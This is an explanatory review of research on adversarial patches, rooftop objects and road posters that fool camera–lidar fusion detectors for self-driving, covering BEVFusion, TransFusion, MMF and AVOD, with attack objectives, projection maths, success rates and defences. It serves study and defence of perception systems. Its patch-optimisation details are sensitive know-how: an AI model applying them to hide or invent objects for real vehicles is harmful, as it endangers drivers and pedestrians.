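# Camera-only adversarial patches against camera–lidar 3D object detectors

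## How camera–lidar detectors work and what an image patch can reach

A 3D object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle and places a 3D box around each one. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "truck" or "traffic cone", and usually a speed. Many research detectors for self-driving use both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A neural network that combines the two is called a fusion detector. Several research groups have tested how fusion detectors behave when someone tampers with the camera image but not the lidar data, usually by putting a printed pattern into the scene. The outcome depends a good deal on how image pixels influence the final boxes, which differs between detectors.

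### What each sensor supplies

A camera image records colour, edges and texture at high resolution, which helps a network tell a bus from a truck, but it doesn't measure depth directly. Lidar measures depth well, but its points are sparse and carry little information about what kind of object reflected them. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, compared a lidar-only detector, PointPillars, with a camera-only one, MonoDIS. On cars, PointPillars had an average precision (explained below) of 68.4%, against 47.8% for MonoDIS. On bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser pulses, PointPillars reached 1.1% and MonoDIS 24.5%, though part of that gap may come from MonoDIS's training, which gave extra weight to rare classes.

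The same paper introduced the nuScenes dataset, on which all the detectors described below have published results. The dataset has 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Six cameras cover the full circle around the car, and a 32-beam lidar on the roof measures positions to within about 2 cm at ranges up to 70 m. Annotators drew 3D boxes around objects for every half second of footage. Researchers train on 700 scenes, validate on 150 and test on 150. The detection task covers ten object classes.

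### Where the two can be combined

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) sorts fusion detectors by the stage at which they combine camera and lidar data. Data-level fusion adds information from one sensor to the other's input before detection begins. PointPainting, for example, attaches to each lidar point the class scores that an image network gave the matching pixel. In feature-level fusion, separate networks called backbones turn the images and the point cloud into features, which are grids of learned numbers, and a later part of the detector merges them. In decision-level fusion, which Baidu's Apollo driving software uses, two complete detectors each produce a list of boxes and a further step reconciles the lists.

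*DeepInteraction* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead groups methods by whether they fuse raw inputs, intermediate features or object proposals, which are early guesses at where objects are. Most methods in its proposal group count as feature-level fusion under Cheng and colleagues' scheme, because the merging still happens inside one network.

The stage at which a detector fuses camera and lidar data affects what an attacker who controls only pixels can corrupt. With decision-level fusion, a patch can corrupt only the camera detector's list of objects, so the damage depends on how much weight that list gets when it is reconciled with the lidar detector's list. A consistency check might detect that the two lists disagree, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, it would still be unclear which one is correct. With data-level fusion, a patch can falsify the image information attached to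 a lidar point while the point's coordinates stay correct. Some data-level methods also generate extra "virtual" points from the image, and a patch can disturb those directly. Feature-level fusion is the most common design among recent detectors, and working out what a patch can affect there requires following a frame through the network.

### One frame through BEVFusion

Two papers published in May 2022, both titled *BEVFusion*, introduced different models of that name. One is from MIT (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) and the other is from Peking University and Alibaba (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2022), so the models are usually called BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU. Both merge camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of features seen from above.

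BEVFusion-MIT takes six camera images from the same moment, each reduced to 256 × 704 pixels. Its image backbone, a small Swin Transformer, turns each image into a 32 × 88 grid of feature vectors, with one cell for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. Placing these features on a map requires depth, which the images lack, so for every cell the network estimates a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the cell's feature vector at each distance along the camera's line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance. This gives about two million points per frame across the six cameras. A pooling step groups the points into squares on the ground, 0.4 m wide in Liu and colleagues' example, and discards their height.

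Meanwhile, a lidar backbone divides the point cloud into small 3D cells, computes features for each, and flattens them into the same kind of map. The network stacks the two maps so that each ground square holds both camera and lidar features. A few convolutional layers then combine each square with its neighbours to compensate for misalignments caused by wrong depth estimates. The last stage locates object centres on the fused map and estimates each object's size, rotation and speed. In the version Cheng and colleagues tested, this stage is a transformer that takes its first proposals from the fused map.

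This design was meant to waste less of the image. Liu and colleagues report that, with a 32-beam scanner, a method that fetches image features only where lidar points land uses fewer than 5% of them. BEVFusion-MIT passes all of them on, including those from empty road and walls. An altered cell can therefore affect a whole line of ground squares stretching away from the camera, and the convolutions spread the disturbance sideways. The depth probabilities also come from the image, so a patch may change both a feature's contents and its position on the map.

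BEVFusion-PKU follows the same outline, but Liang and colleagues chose it so that the camera stream would keep working without lidar. In earlier fusion methods, the lidar points or lidar proposals determined which image features the network used, so a lidar failure disabled the camera stream too. BEVFusion-PKU's camera stream uses a larger backbone, Dual-Swin-Tiny, on images of 448 × 800 pixels, and projects the features into 3D with estimated depth using Lift-Splat-Shoot. It folds the height dimension into the feature vector instead of pooling over it. The lidar stream is interchangeable, and one of the three that Liang and colleagues tried comes from TransFusion, described next.

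The merging step is short enough to write out:

F_fused = f_adaptive( f_static( [F_camera, F_lidar] ) )

The square brackets stand for stacking the two maps. The function f_static is a 3 × 3 convolution that blends them with fixed, learned weights. The function f_adaptive averages each feature channel over the entire map, uses those averages to compute a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its factor. Because the averages cover the whole map, a disturbance in one corner slightly changes the factors applied everywhere else.

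### One frame through TransFusion

*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) instead makes a first set of boxes from lidar and then adds most of the image information.

The lidar backbone produces a BEV feature map, from which the network computes a heatmap for each object class. A high value means that an object of that class is probably centred there. The 200 strongest peaks become queries, which are the transformer's form of proposals. Each query consists of a position and a vector of numbers describing the supposed object. The first decoder layer relates the queries to one another and to the lidar map, and outputs an initial box for each query.

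The second decoder layer projects each initial box into the camera image and collects image features around it by cross-attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the match between the query and each feature. Bai and colleagues multiply those weights by a mask that fades with distance from the centre of the projected box:

M(i, j) = exp( −[(i − c_x)² + (j − c_y)²] / (σ r²) )

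Here (c_x, c_y) is the projected centre, r is the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the projected box, and σ is a constant that sets the mask's width. If σ = 1, the mask is 0.37 one radius from the centre, 0.02 at two radii and about 0.0001 at three. A patch on the road three radii from a pedestrian thus directly adds almost nothing to that pedestrian's query. It may still affect the query indirectly if the image backbone has mixed distant pixels into the features near the pedestrian.

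The image also affects an earlier step, the choice of queries. Small or distant objects may return too few laser pulses to make a peak in the lidar heatmap. The network therefore collapses each image's features along the vertical axis, relates them to the lidar map, and computes a second heatmap from the combination. It averages the two heatmaps before picking the queries. A patch can affect the second heatmap but not the lidar-only one, which has equal weight in the average.

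### Four other detectors

DeepInteraction, by Yang and colleagues, keeps separate image and lidar representations instead of merging them into one map. The two representations exchange information in the encoder. The detector generates its first queries as TransFusion does, then refines the boxes in five decoder layers that alternate between the image and the lidar.

*Unifying Voxel-based Representation with Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents UVTR, which puts both sensors' features into a shared 3D grid that keeps the height dimension. A transformer decoder then samples the grid at learned positions. PointAugmenting, a data-level method, attaches features from a convolutional image network to the lidar points and runs detection on the resulting point cloud.

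Several robustness studies use BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, for comparison. According to *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the network fills each square of its map by cross-attention to the camera images and reuses the maps from earlier frames.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives every box a detection score, its confidence from 0 to 1, and the user ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Cheng and colleagues use 0.3. In TransFusion, the score is the geometric mean of the heatmap value and the class probability. An object with a heatmap value of 0.8 and a class probability of 0.9 scores √0.72, or about 0.85. If a patch reduces the class probability to 0.2, the score falls to 0.4, which is still above the threshold. If the patch also halves the heatmap value, the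 score falls to about 0.28 and the detector misses the object. A large drop in detection score is therefore a separate result from a missed object, and a study may report only one of them.

To grade a detector over many frames, nuScenes counts a predicted box as correct when its centre is within a set distance of a real object's centre, measured on the ground plane. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the score threshold raises recall and tends to lower precision. Average precision (AP) is the normalised area under the curve of precision against recall, leaving out the parts where either is under 10%. Caesar and colleagues compute AP for each of the ten classes at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of those 40 values.

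The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes that did match:

NDS = (1/10) × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error)) ]

The sum runs over five average errors, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). PointPillars had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Five times the mAP is 1.525, and subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.00. A tenth of the total is 0.4525, which Caesar and colleagues report as 45.3%. Higher is better for both mAP and NDS, but NDS is less sensitive to a vanishing attack. If a patch lowers mAP by 20 points by hiding objects, and the remaining boxes are as accurate as before, NDS falls by only 10.

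### Patches and attackers

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker computes to make a model produce errors on images containing it. An attacker can print a patch and put it in the street, unlike the other common kind of adversarial input, which is faint noise spread over the whole image. Computing a patch resembles training a network, except that the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the patch's colours to increase the network's errors, instead of adjusting the weights to reduce them.

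Cheng and colleagues write the patched image as

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

where x is the original image, p is the patch as it would appear in that image, M is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They then look for the p that minimises the average squared detection score that the network gives for x′ and the lidar data l. The lidar term carries no alteration, and in this sense the attack is camera-only.

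To improve p step by step, the attacker needs the gradients, which are the rates at which each score changes with each pixel. Computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker who has both the weights and the gradients is called white-box. A black-box attacker has neither, and commonly makes a patch on another model in the hope that its effect will transfer to the target model.

A patch computed for a single photograph may stop working when the car moves forward a metre or a cloud passes. Researchers therefore average the objective over many frames, draw the patch in each frame at the size and angle it would have from that viewpoint, and randomly vary its brightness, contrast and saturation. This technique is called Expectation over Transformation. Zhu and colleagues note that many studies also restrict the patch to colours a printer can reproduce. A patch that has to work across many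 frames, objects or scenes is called a universal patch. It is harder to make than a patch computed separately for each frame, and results for the two are not comparable.

### How one altered image feature spreads

In an appendix Cheng and colleagues reduce fusion to a single step that fits on paper. Two image features, a₁ and a₂, and three lidar features, b₁, b₂ and b₃, feed three fused features. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of all five inputs:

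cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

The paper's version is in symbols, and the numbers here are for illustration. The image features a₁ and a₂ are 2 and 1, and the lidar features are 1, 3 and 2. The fused features c₁, c₂ and c₃ are weighted sums of these five inputs. In the same order, the weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for c₁, −0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 for c₂, and 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 for c₃. If a patch raises a₁ from 2 to 6 and leaves the other four inputs unchanged, each fused feature changes by 4 times its weight on a₁.

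| Fused feature | Weight on a₁ | Before the patch | With the patch | With a₁ left out of the fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| c₂ | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| c₃ | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The three lidar inputs are unchanged, but the fused features c₁ and c₂ are different, and so is the input to every later layer that uses them. The third fused feature, c₃, stays the same because its weight on a₁ is zero, but few weights in a trained network are exactly zero.

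The last column shows a design that passes on only a₂ and the lidar features. The fused values differ from those of the first design because the network has less information. They are the same whether a₁ is 2, 6 or 600, so the patch's change to a₁ does not affect them.

The example shows that a camera-only attack is possible in principle. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a real detector, where the many later layers may damp or amplify a disturbance. BEVFusion resembles the first design in that every image feature enters the merged map. TransFusion is between the two designs because its mask multiplies distant image features by numbers close to zero.

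### Why lidar was expected to protect the detector

Researchers commonly regarded fusion as a defence in itself because its sensors back each other up. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that using several kinds of sensor protects against failure, bad conditions and even sabotage. A sticker cannot change the time a laser pulse takes to return from a car, so the lidar still provides evidence of a solid object even if the car's colour changes. These detectors also rely mainly on lidar and lose little accuracy without their cameras. Earlier attacks on fusion detectors had mostly interfered with the lidar, using lasers and photodiodes or specially shaped objects from industrial 3D printers, all of which cost far more than a printed sheet.

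Tests with ordinary image damage supported the expectation. When Bai and colleagues set the features of all six images to zero, TransFusion's mAP fell from 65.6% to 61.7%. Zhu and colleagues applied twelve kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion. Under the worst, a zoom blur, BEVFusion-MIT fell from 68.5% to 61.9% and TransFusion from 67.2% to 65.5%. The camera-only BEVFormer fell from 37.0% to 2.7% under the same blur.

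But blur and missing images are accidents that push the image features in no particular direction, while an attacker searches for a patch that pushes them in the most harmful one. Neither BEVFusion nor TransFusion has a step that compares the lidar's evidence with the camera's and rejects the camera's when they conflict. TransFusion comes closest, since it computes a set of boxes from lidar first, but the boxes from its second layer then replace them. Bai and colleagues note that an operator could switch off the image stage after learning that a camera had failed, but a camera pointed at a patch still works normally and delivers a sharp, accurate picture.

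## A textured object on a car roof, tested in 2021

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) were one of the first groups to search deliberately for such a weakness in a fusion detector, and they used a solid object instead of a flat patch. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, they placed a computer-generated object on the roofs of cars in recorded driving scenes and searched for a shape and colouring that would make the detector miss the car underneath. The object appeared in both the lidar data and the camera image, so this was not a camera-only attack. But they also repeated the search using one sensor at a time, and found that the image contributed far more to the errors than the lidar data did.

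### The detector and the object

The detector was MMF, which Liang, Yang and colleagues developed at Uber's self-driving division and described in *Multi-Task Multi-Sensor Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2020). Like BEVFusion, MMF fuses features inside one network, but it starts from the map instead of the image. For each square of the map, it finds the nearest lidar point, projects that point into the image and fetches the image feature at that pixel. A small network processes this feature together with the distance between the square and the lidar point, and MMF adds the output to the square's lidar features. MMF fills gaps in the lidar data with depths it estimates from both sensors.

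The rooftop object began as a sphere made of 320 triangles, each with its own 5 × 5 grid of colours. The search could change the colours and move the corners, up to a limit of 0.8 m in each horizontal direction and 0.5 m vertically. For each frame, Tu and colleagues estimated where the car's roof was, simulated the laser pulses that would hit the object, and drew the object into the camera image under simulated sunlight. They discarded any points and pixels that something nearer would have blocked. The simulation left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials, and the tests used no physical object.

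A single object had to work on every car in a dataset, which makes this a universal attack. To hide the cars, the search minimised

L_hide = Σ −IoU(b, b*) × log(1 − score(b))

where b* is the car's true box and the sum runs over every proposal b that overlaps it and scores above 0.1. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. With natural logarithms, a perfectly placed proposal adds 2.3 to the sum if its score is 0.9, but only 0.22 if its score is 0.2. The search therefore gains most by lowering the scores of confident, well-placed proposals. The full objective also rewarded high scores for boxes where there was no object, with the same weight, and penalised jagged surfaces.

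### Which sensor carried the attack

Tu and colleagues ran their tests on 12,284 vehicles from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and 77,818 from XENITH, which a fleet of self-driving cars recorded by day in North American cities. On each dataset, they ran the search with gradients through the lidar branch only, the image branch only, and both. They used an object with a random shape and colours as a control.

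The object appeared in both the lidar data and the image in every condition. Switching off the gradients through a branch only prevented the search from exploiting that branch.

A car counted as hidden if MMF detected it without the object but produced no box with an IoU above 0.7 when the object was in place. A false detection was a new box that had an IoU below 0.3 with every real object and didn't overlap any earlier detection. The overall success rate counted attacks that caused either error.

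| Dataset | Gradients used | Car hidden | False detection | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENITH | None (random object) | 5.06% | 4.15% | 9.17% |
| XENITH | Lidar only | 9.52% | 6.21% | 15.33% |
| XENITH | Image only | 42.81% | 10.78% | 49.59% |
| XENITH | Both | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |
| KITTI | None (random object) | 5.68% | 2.01% | 7.64% |
| KITTI | Lidar only | 7.99% | 2.36% | 10.11% |
| KITTI | Image only | 26.06% | 3.40% | 28.43% |
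| KITTI | Both | 32.76% | 4.38% | 34.68% |

Adding lidar gradients to image gradients raised the success rate by only 0.17 percentage points on XENITH, but by about 6 points on KITTI. A search using lidar gradients alone did only slightly better than a random object on either dataset.

The comparison somewhat favours the image. Lidar gradients can change only the object's shape, because the simulated laser returns don't depend on colour. Image gradients can change both colour and shape, since the object's outline also affects the pixels. The image-only search could therefore change more about the object, and it may have produced a shape that also gave unusual lidar returns.

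Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar rooftop test on KITTI, reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021). Their fusion detector, EPNet, adds image features to lidar points. For the image-only condition, they kept the object a plain sphere and optimised only its colours. A grey sphere hid 5.45% of the cars that EPNet had previously detected, and the sphere with optimised colours hid 48.64%. Since the sphere's shape was the same in both cases, the difference came from the image. Optimising only the shape of a grey object barely raised the figure, to 5.91%, but optimising shape and colour together raised it to 63.19%, nearly 15 points more than optimising colour alone.

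Tu and colleagues also attacked a lidar-only detector through the object's shape, with overall success rates of 32.60% on XENITH and 33.23% on KITTI. The same kind of attack on MMF, the fusion detector, reached 15.33% and 10.11%. The image features made MMF harder to mislead through shape but also exposed it to attacks through colour. On KITTI the two effects roughly cancelled out, since the highest success rate against MMF was 34.68%. On XENITH, MMF was clearly easier to attack than the lidar-only detector.

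All of these rooftop tests altered the lidar data, because even a plain sphere adds points above the car. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) changed only the image. They attacked AVOD, an older fusion detector that crops image and lidar features for each proposal and combines them. They optimised a universal patch and pasted it digitally onto vehicles in KITTI images. The patch hid 64.03% of the vehicles, while random-noise patches in the same places hid none.

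They also measured how much AVOD relies on lidar. They paired the image from each of 600 samples with the lidar data from every sample, which gave 360,000 combinations. AVOD still drew 91% of the boxes correctly when judged against the lidar scene. A detector can therefore follow the lidar almost everywhere when the two sensors disagree by accident, but still miss a vehicle when someone has optimised the image to fool the detector.

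### False detections far from the object

The rooftop object also caused MMF to report vehicles that didn't exist, some far beyond the car carrying the object. Tu and colleagues trace these distant errors to the step that matches lidar points with pixels. Two things that are far apart in 3D can be next to each other in an image, so a small matching error in the image can become a very large error in 3D.

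For example, if the car is 15 m away and the camera's focal length is 700 pixels, five pixels correspond to about 11 cm at the car's distance. A lidar point that projects five pixels outside the object's edge may lie on a wall 60 m away. If MMF takes the image feature for that point from five pixels too far toward the object, it places a feature of the rooftop object on the map 45 m behind the car. MMF's final image features have a quarter of the image's resolution, so five pixels is little more than one feature cell.

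Such a shift can happen in two ways. First, the image backbone mixes neighbouring pixels, so the object influences features outside its own outline. Second, the sensors record at different moments, because a camera captures its image almost at once while a spinning lidar collects its points one after another. A lidar that turns ten times a second may measure a point 0.05 seconds before the camera takes its picture. In that time, a vehicle turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by one degree. Unless the software corrects for this motion, the point's projection is off by about 12 pixels in the example above.

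Tu and colleagues reported that strong image features dominated the fused features at long range. Sparse lidar returns at that distance probably contributed to this, because they leave the lidar features with less evidence to outweigh a misleading image.

False detections were much rarer than hidden cars. On XENITH, the object optimised through both sensors caused a false detection in 11.77% of attacks, compared with 4.15% for the random object. The camera can't be the only cause, because the attack on the lidar-only detector produced false detections at nearly the same rate, 10.70%. On KITTI, the lidar-only detector's rate was slightly higher than MMF's, at 4.84% compared with 4.38%. The overall rates also don't separate distant false detections from nearby ones, so the case for the pixel-matching explanation rests on the individual examples that the paper traces through MMF's image features.

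### Defences

Tu and colleagues tried three defences on XENITH, where the attack's success rate was 49.76% without a defence. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image, lowered it only to 49.60%. They suggest this is because an object optimised to work from many distances and angles doesn't depend on fine detail.

Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked examples so that it learns to give correct answers despite them, worked much better. Optimising a new object for every training step would have taken too long, so the researchers kept improving the same one, updating it five times for each update to the detector. This reduced the attack's success rate to 14.97%. They then added feature denoising, which uses averaging blocks throughout the image backbone to smooth out irregular features, and the rate fell to 10.82%. Average precision on unattacked data fell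 only slightly, from 84.64% to 83.97%.

Adversarial training with denoising cut the share of hidden cars from 43.15% to 3.57%, below the 5.06% that a random object hid from the undefended detector. It reduced false detections much less, from 11.77% to 7.53%, still well above the random object's 4.15%. Training can make the image features less misleading, but it doesn't change which pixel MMF assigns to which lidar point. Tu and colleagues conclude that a fusion step would have to account for 3D geometry and the time at which the lidar measured each point. They also warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

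On AVOD, the defences reduced invented objects more than hidden ones. Park and colleagues ran these tests with faint noise over the image instead of a patch. Adversarial training reduced the success rate for hiding vehicles from 94% to 63%, and for inventing them from 89% to 51%. A fusion layer and training objective designed to tolerate noise in one sensor reduced the rates to 80% and 39%. Both defences lowered ordinary accuracy. The results may differ from those on MMF because AVOD crops a whole region of the image for each proposal, so it doesn't depend on matching single points to single pixels.

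### Invented and moved objects

The noise attack on AVOD is the clearest evidence that changes to the image alone can make a fusion detector report an object that isn't there. It succeeded in 89.1% of attempts for vehicles and 91.33% for pedestrians and cyclists, even though Park and colleagues had removed all candidate boxes without lidar points, a simple precaution that a manufacturer might take. But they computed the noise with full access to the model and could alter individual pixels, which a printed patch cannot do. Creating a false detection also took much more distortion than hiding an object, with a median of over 1.3 per pixel against roughly 0.28. They used their universal patch only to hide vehicles.

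A higher-profile figure for invented objects comes from an attack that altered data from both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) inserted pictures of cars and pedestrians into KITTI images and matching clusters of points into the lidar data. The detector reported the non-existent object in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. Every scene contained fake lidar points, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the pictures alone.

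Flat patterns on the road have made detectors without lidar report vehicles that weren't there. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that look like ordinary road surface. They trained an image generator on more than 2,000 drone photographs of roads and rewarded it for posters that made a detector report a vehicle. They then adjusted the poster to each scene. In simulation, they placed 2 × 4 m posters on the road in nuScenes frames, 7 to 10 m from the car, and counted a success when the detector placed a box within 2 m of the poster's centre.

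The posters succeeded between 37.3% and 62.6% of the time across six camera-only detectors, all versions of BEVDet, BEVDet4D or BEVFormer. Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%. On the detector with the 62.6% result, posters taken straight from the generator, without adjustment to each scene, succeeded only 23.4% of the time. The 23.4% figure is the fairer one to compare with universal patches.

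Wang and colleagues also printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it with a detector trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 49.4% of frames in sunlight and 28.3% in shade. Their test platform carried a 16-beam lidar, but they used it only to label the training data.

An ordinary photograph of a vehicle, laid flat on the simulated road, fooled one version of BEVDet4D in 45.1% of attempts, almost as often as the optimised poster (49.1%). A lidar would add evidence that these detectors lacked, because a flat sheet gives no returns above the road surface. In TransFusion, the lidar-only heatmap should have no peak at the poster, so averaging it with the other heatmap would halve the other's value there. BEVFusion has no equivalent step. This work did not test whether either model would report a vehicle at the poster.

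In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed to move a detected object rather than hide it or create a false one. They designed a fixed pattern for the body of a vehicle. As another car drives past, its viewing angle changes, and the pattern shifts the detected box a little further in each frame. The tracking and prediction software can then treat a parked or steadily driving vehicle as one that is cutting in.

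Ju and colleagues rendered the patterns onto vehicles in 220 nuScenes scenarios and optimised them over three consecutive frames. In the strongest case on scenes outside the training set, the detected box moved by an average of 0.18, 0.37 and 0.70 m in the successive frames. Across the main tests, the simulated car braked hard, at 3 m/s² or more, in 55.3% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62.2% with another. The highest rate, 87.5%, came from eight scenarios in which the team optimised and tested the pattern on the same scenes. All three detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++, use camera images. The team names sensor fusion as a possible defence but notes that other researchers have successfully attacked fusion systems.

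Neither the road posters nor the moving-box patterns have therefore been shown to affect a detector that receives lidar data. *SABER*'s 2025 survey of related work likewise lists earlier ground posters, which made detectors report nonexistent objects, among attacks on camera-only detectors. For fusion detectors, the evidence that patches can hide objects is far stronger than the evidence that they can shift objects' detected positions. Cheng and colleagues also designed their patches to make objects disappear.

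However, some of the cars counted as hidden in the rooftop results may have been detected in the wrong place. Under the 0.7 IoU rule, a car 1.9 m wide counts as hidden if its predicted box has the right size and heading but is shifted sideways by about 34 cm. In their success rates, Tu and colleagues and Abdelfattah and colleagues don't separate such cars from those the detector missed altogether.

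## Patches of growing size on TransFusion and BEVFusion

TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT are newer designs than MMF, EPNet and AVOD. Zhu and colleagues ran the same set of patch attacks on both, using the roughly 6,000 annotated frames of the nuScenes validation set. The patches changed only the images, not the lidar data. BEVFusion lost more accuracy than TransFusion in every test. Both models lost much less accuracy when one pattern had to work on many objects.

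The attacks were white-box, and the researchers computed separate patches for each model. They searched for the patch colours that most increase the loss, the measure of error that the detector's training minimises. The loss grows when the detector misses an object, misclassifies it, misplaces its box or reports something that isn't there. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, optimised only for lower detection scores. A fall in mAP in the TransFusion and BEVFusion tests can therefore come from several kinds of error, and the published figures don't separate them.

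### Four ways of applying the patches

In the per-frame setting, every object in every frame gets its own patch. Zhu and colleagues projected the centre of the object's 3D box into the image and pasted a patch there, at 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the size of the object's 2D box. An object visible to two cameras gets a different pattern in each image. They adjusted the colours in 20 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser. Nobody could do this with printed patches, because they would need replacing every half second. The setting measures how sensitive a detector is to pixels on the objects themselves.

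The category setting uses the same positions and sizes but only one pattern for each class, such as cars or pedestrians. Each pattern is 100 × 100 pixels and is resized to fit each object. The search went through the dataset three times. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of frames for testing the patterns. If Zhu and colleagues optimised and tested them on the same frames, the results overstate how well the patterns would work on new ones.

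Both settings use a flat shape pasted onto the image without regard to the viewing angle. For the other two settings, Zhu and colleagues gave each patch a size and position in the 3D scene and computed how it would appear in each camera image. A projection matrix converts a patch corner from lidar coordinates into camera values x_c, y_c and z_c, where z_c is the depth. The corner appears at the pixel (x_c/z_c, y_c/z_c). Because of the division by depth, a patch 60 pixels wide at 10 m is 20 pixels wide at 30 m.

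The four projected corners form a quadrilateral in the image. To colour the pixel at row h and column w inside it, the program looks up a point on the original patch:

patch row = (a·h + b·w + c) / (g·h + k·w + 1)

patch column = (d·h + e·w + f) / (g·h + k·w + 1)

Each corner gives two equations, so four corners are enough to solve for the eight coefficients. The lookup is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the detector's loss back to the patch.

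The multi-view setting applies this projection to objects where neighbouring cameras' views overlap. One pattern must now work from two viewpoints, although the search still computes a new pattern for each frame. Zhu and colleagues scored only these objects, so this setting has its own baseline, which is about 10 points lower for both fusion detectors.

In the scene-constant setting, patches cover parts of the surfaces around each object and keep the same pattern for a whole scene of about 40 annotated frames. A pattern on a parked van has to work while the car approaches and passes it, so the search maximises the average loss over the scene. Each object still has its own pattern, computed for that drive. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhu and colleagues with introducing patches for BEV detectors that stay consistent in space and time.

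### Patch size and the gap between the two models

All figures in this table are mAP, in per cent. Zhu and colleagues tested the two 3D settings only at 5% and 10%.

| Setting | Detector | No patch | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame | TransFusion | 67.2 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 46.5 |
| Per-frame | BEVFusion | 68.5 | 57.0 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 29.1 |
| Category | TransFusion | 67.2 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
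| Category | BEVFusion | 68.5 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| Multi-view (overlap areas only) | TransFusion | 58.4 | – | – | 52.6 | 50.7 |
| Multi-view (overlap areas only) | BEVFusion | 58.3 | – | – | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| Scene-constant | TransFusion | 67.2 | – | – | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Scene-constant | BEVFusion | 68.5 | – | – | 54.9 | 49.1 |

With per-frame patches, BEVFusion lost 11.5 points at the smallest size, about as much as TransFusion lost at 5%. These patches are very small. On BEVFusion's reduced images, a car might fill a 60 × 40 pixel box. If the percentage refers to area, which the paper doesn't specify, a 1% patch on that car is 6 × 4 pixels, smaller than the 8 × 8 blocks that the image backbone turns into features. A 10% patch is about 19 × 13 pixels.

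Most of the gap between the models appeared at the smaller patch sizes. Enlarging the patch from 5% to 10% lowered TransFusion's score by another 9.1 points and BEVFusion's by another 10.0. TransFusion's score fell fairly steadily as the patch grew, while BEVFusion's fell fastest at the start.

At a patch size of 10%, TransFusion's NDS fell from 70.9 to 60.1 and BEVFusion's from 71.4 to 49.5. Since mAP makes up half of NDS, the fall in mAP accounts for about 10.4 of TransFusion's 10.8 points and 19.7 of BEVFusion's 21.9. This suggests that the boxes that still matched real objects were almost as accurate as before, and that most of the damage came from missed objects, false detections, or correct boxes that now scored lower than wrong ones.

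The patches made both detectors less accurate than they would have been without images. TransFusion lost 3.9 points when Bai and colleagues blanked the image features from all six cameras, but 20.7 points with per-frame patches covering a tenth of each object's image box. Cheng and colleagues list an mAP of 57.6% for a version of BEVFusion-MIT trained on lidar alone. The full model fell below that with per-frame patches of 1% and with scene-constant patches of 5%.

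The ratio between the two detectors' losses was largest in the multi-view setting, where BEVFusion lost 28.8 mAP points with 10% patches, nearly four times TransFusion's 7.7. At the same size, BEVFusion lost 19.4 points and TransFusion 8.3 with scene-constant patches, and 7.1 and 2.2 with category patches. BEVFusion started 1.3 points ahead, so it still had slightly higher mAP with category patches of 1% or 2%, despite losing more. Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFusion's weakness to its use of image features when it generates proposals.

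### The cost of sharing a pattern

At the 10% patch size, changing from per-frame to category patches reduced TransFusion's mAP loss from 20.7 points to 2.2, a drop of about 89%, and BEVFusion's from 39.4 to 7.1, a drop of about 82%. Category patches were about as damaging as ordinary image corruption, since each detector's mAP was only half a point lower than under the zoom blur in the same paper.

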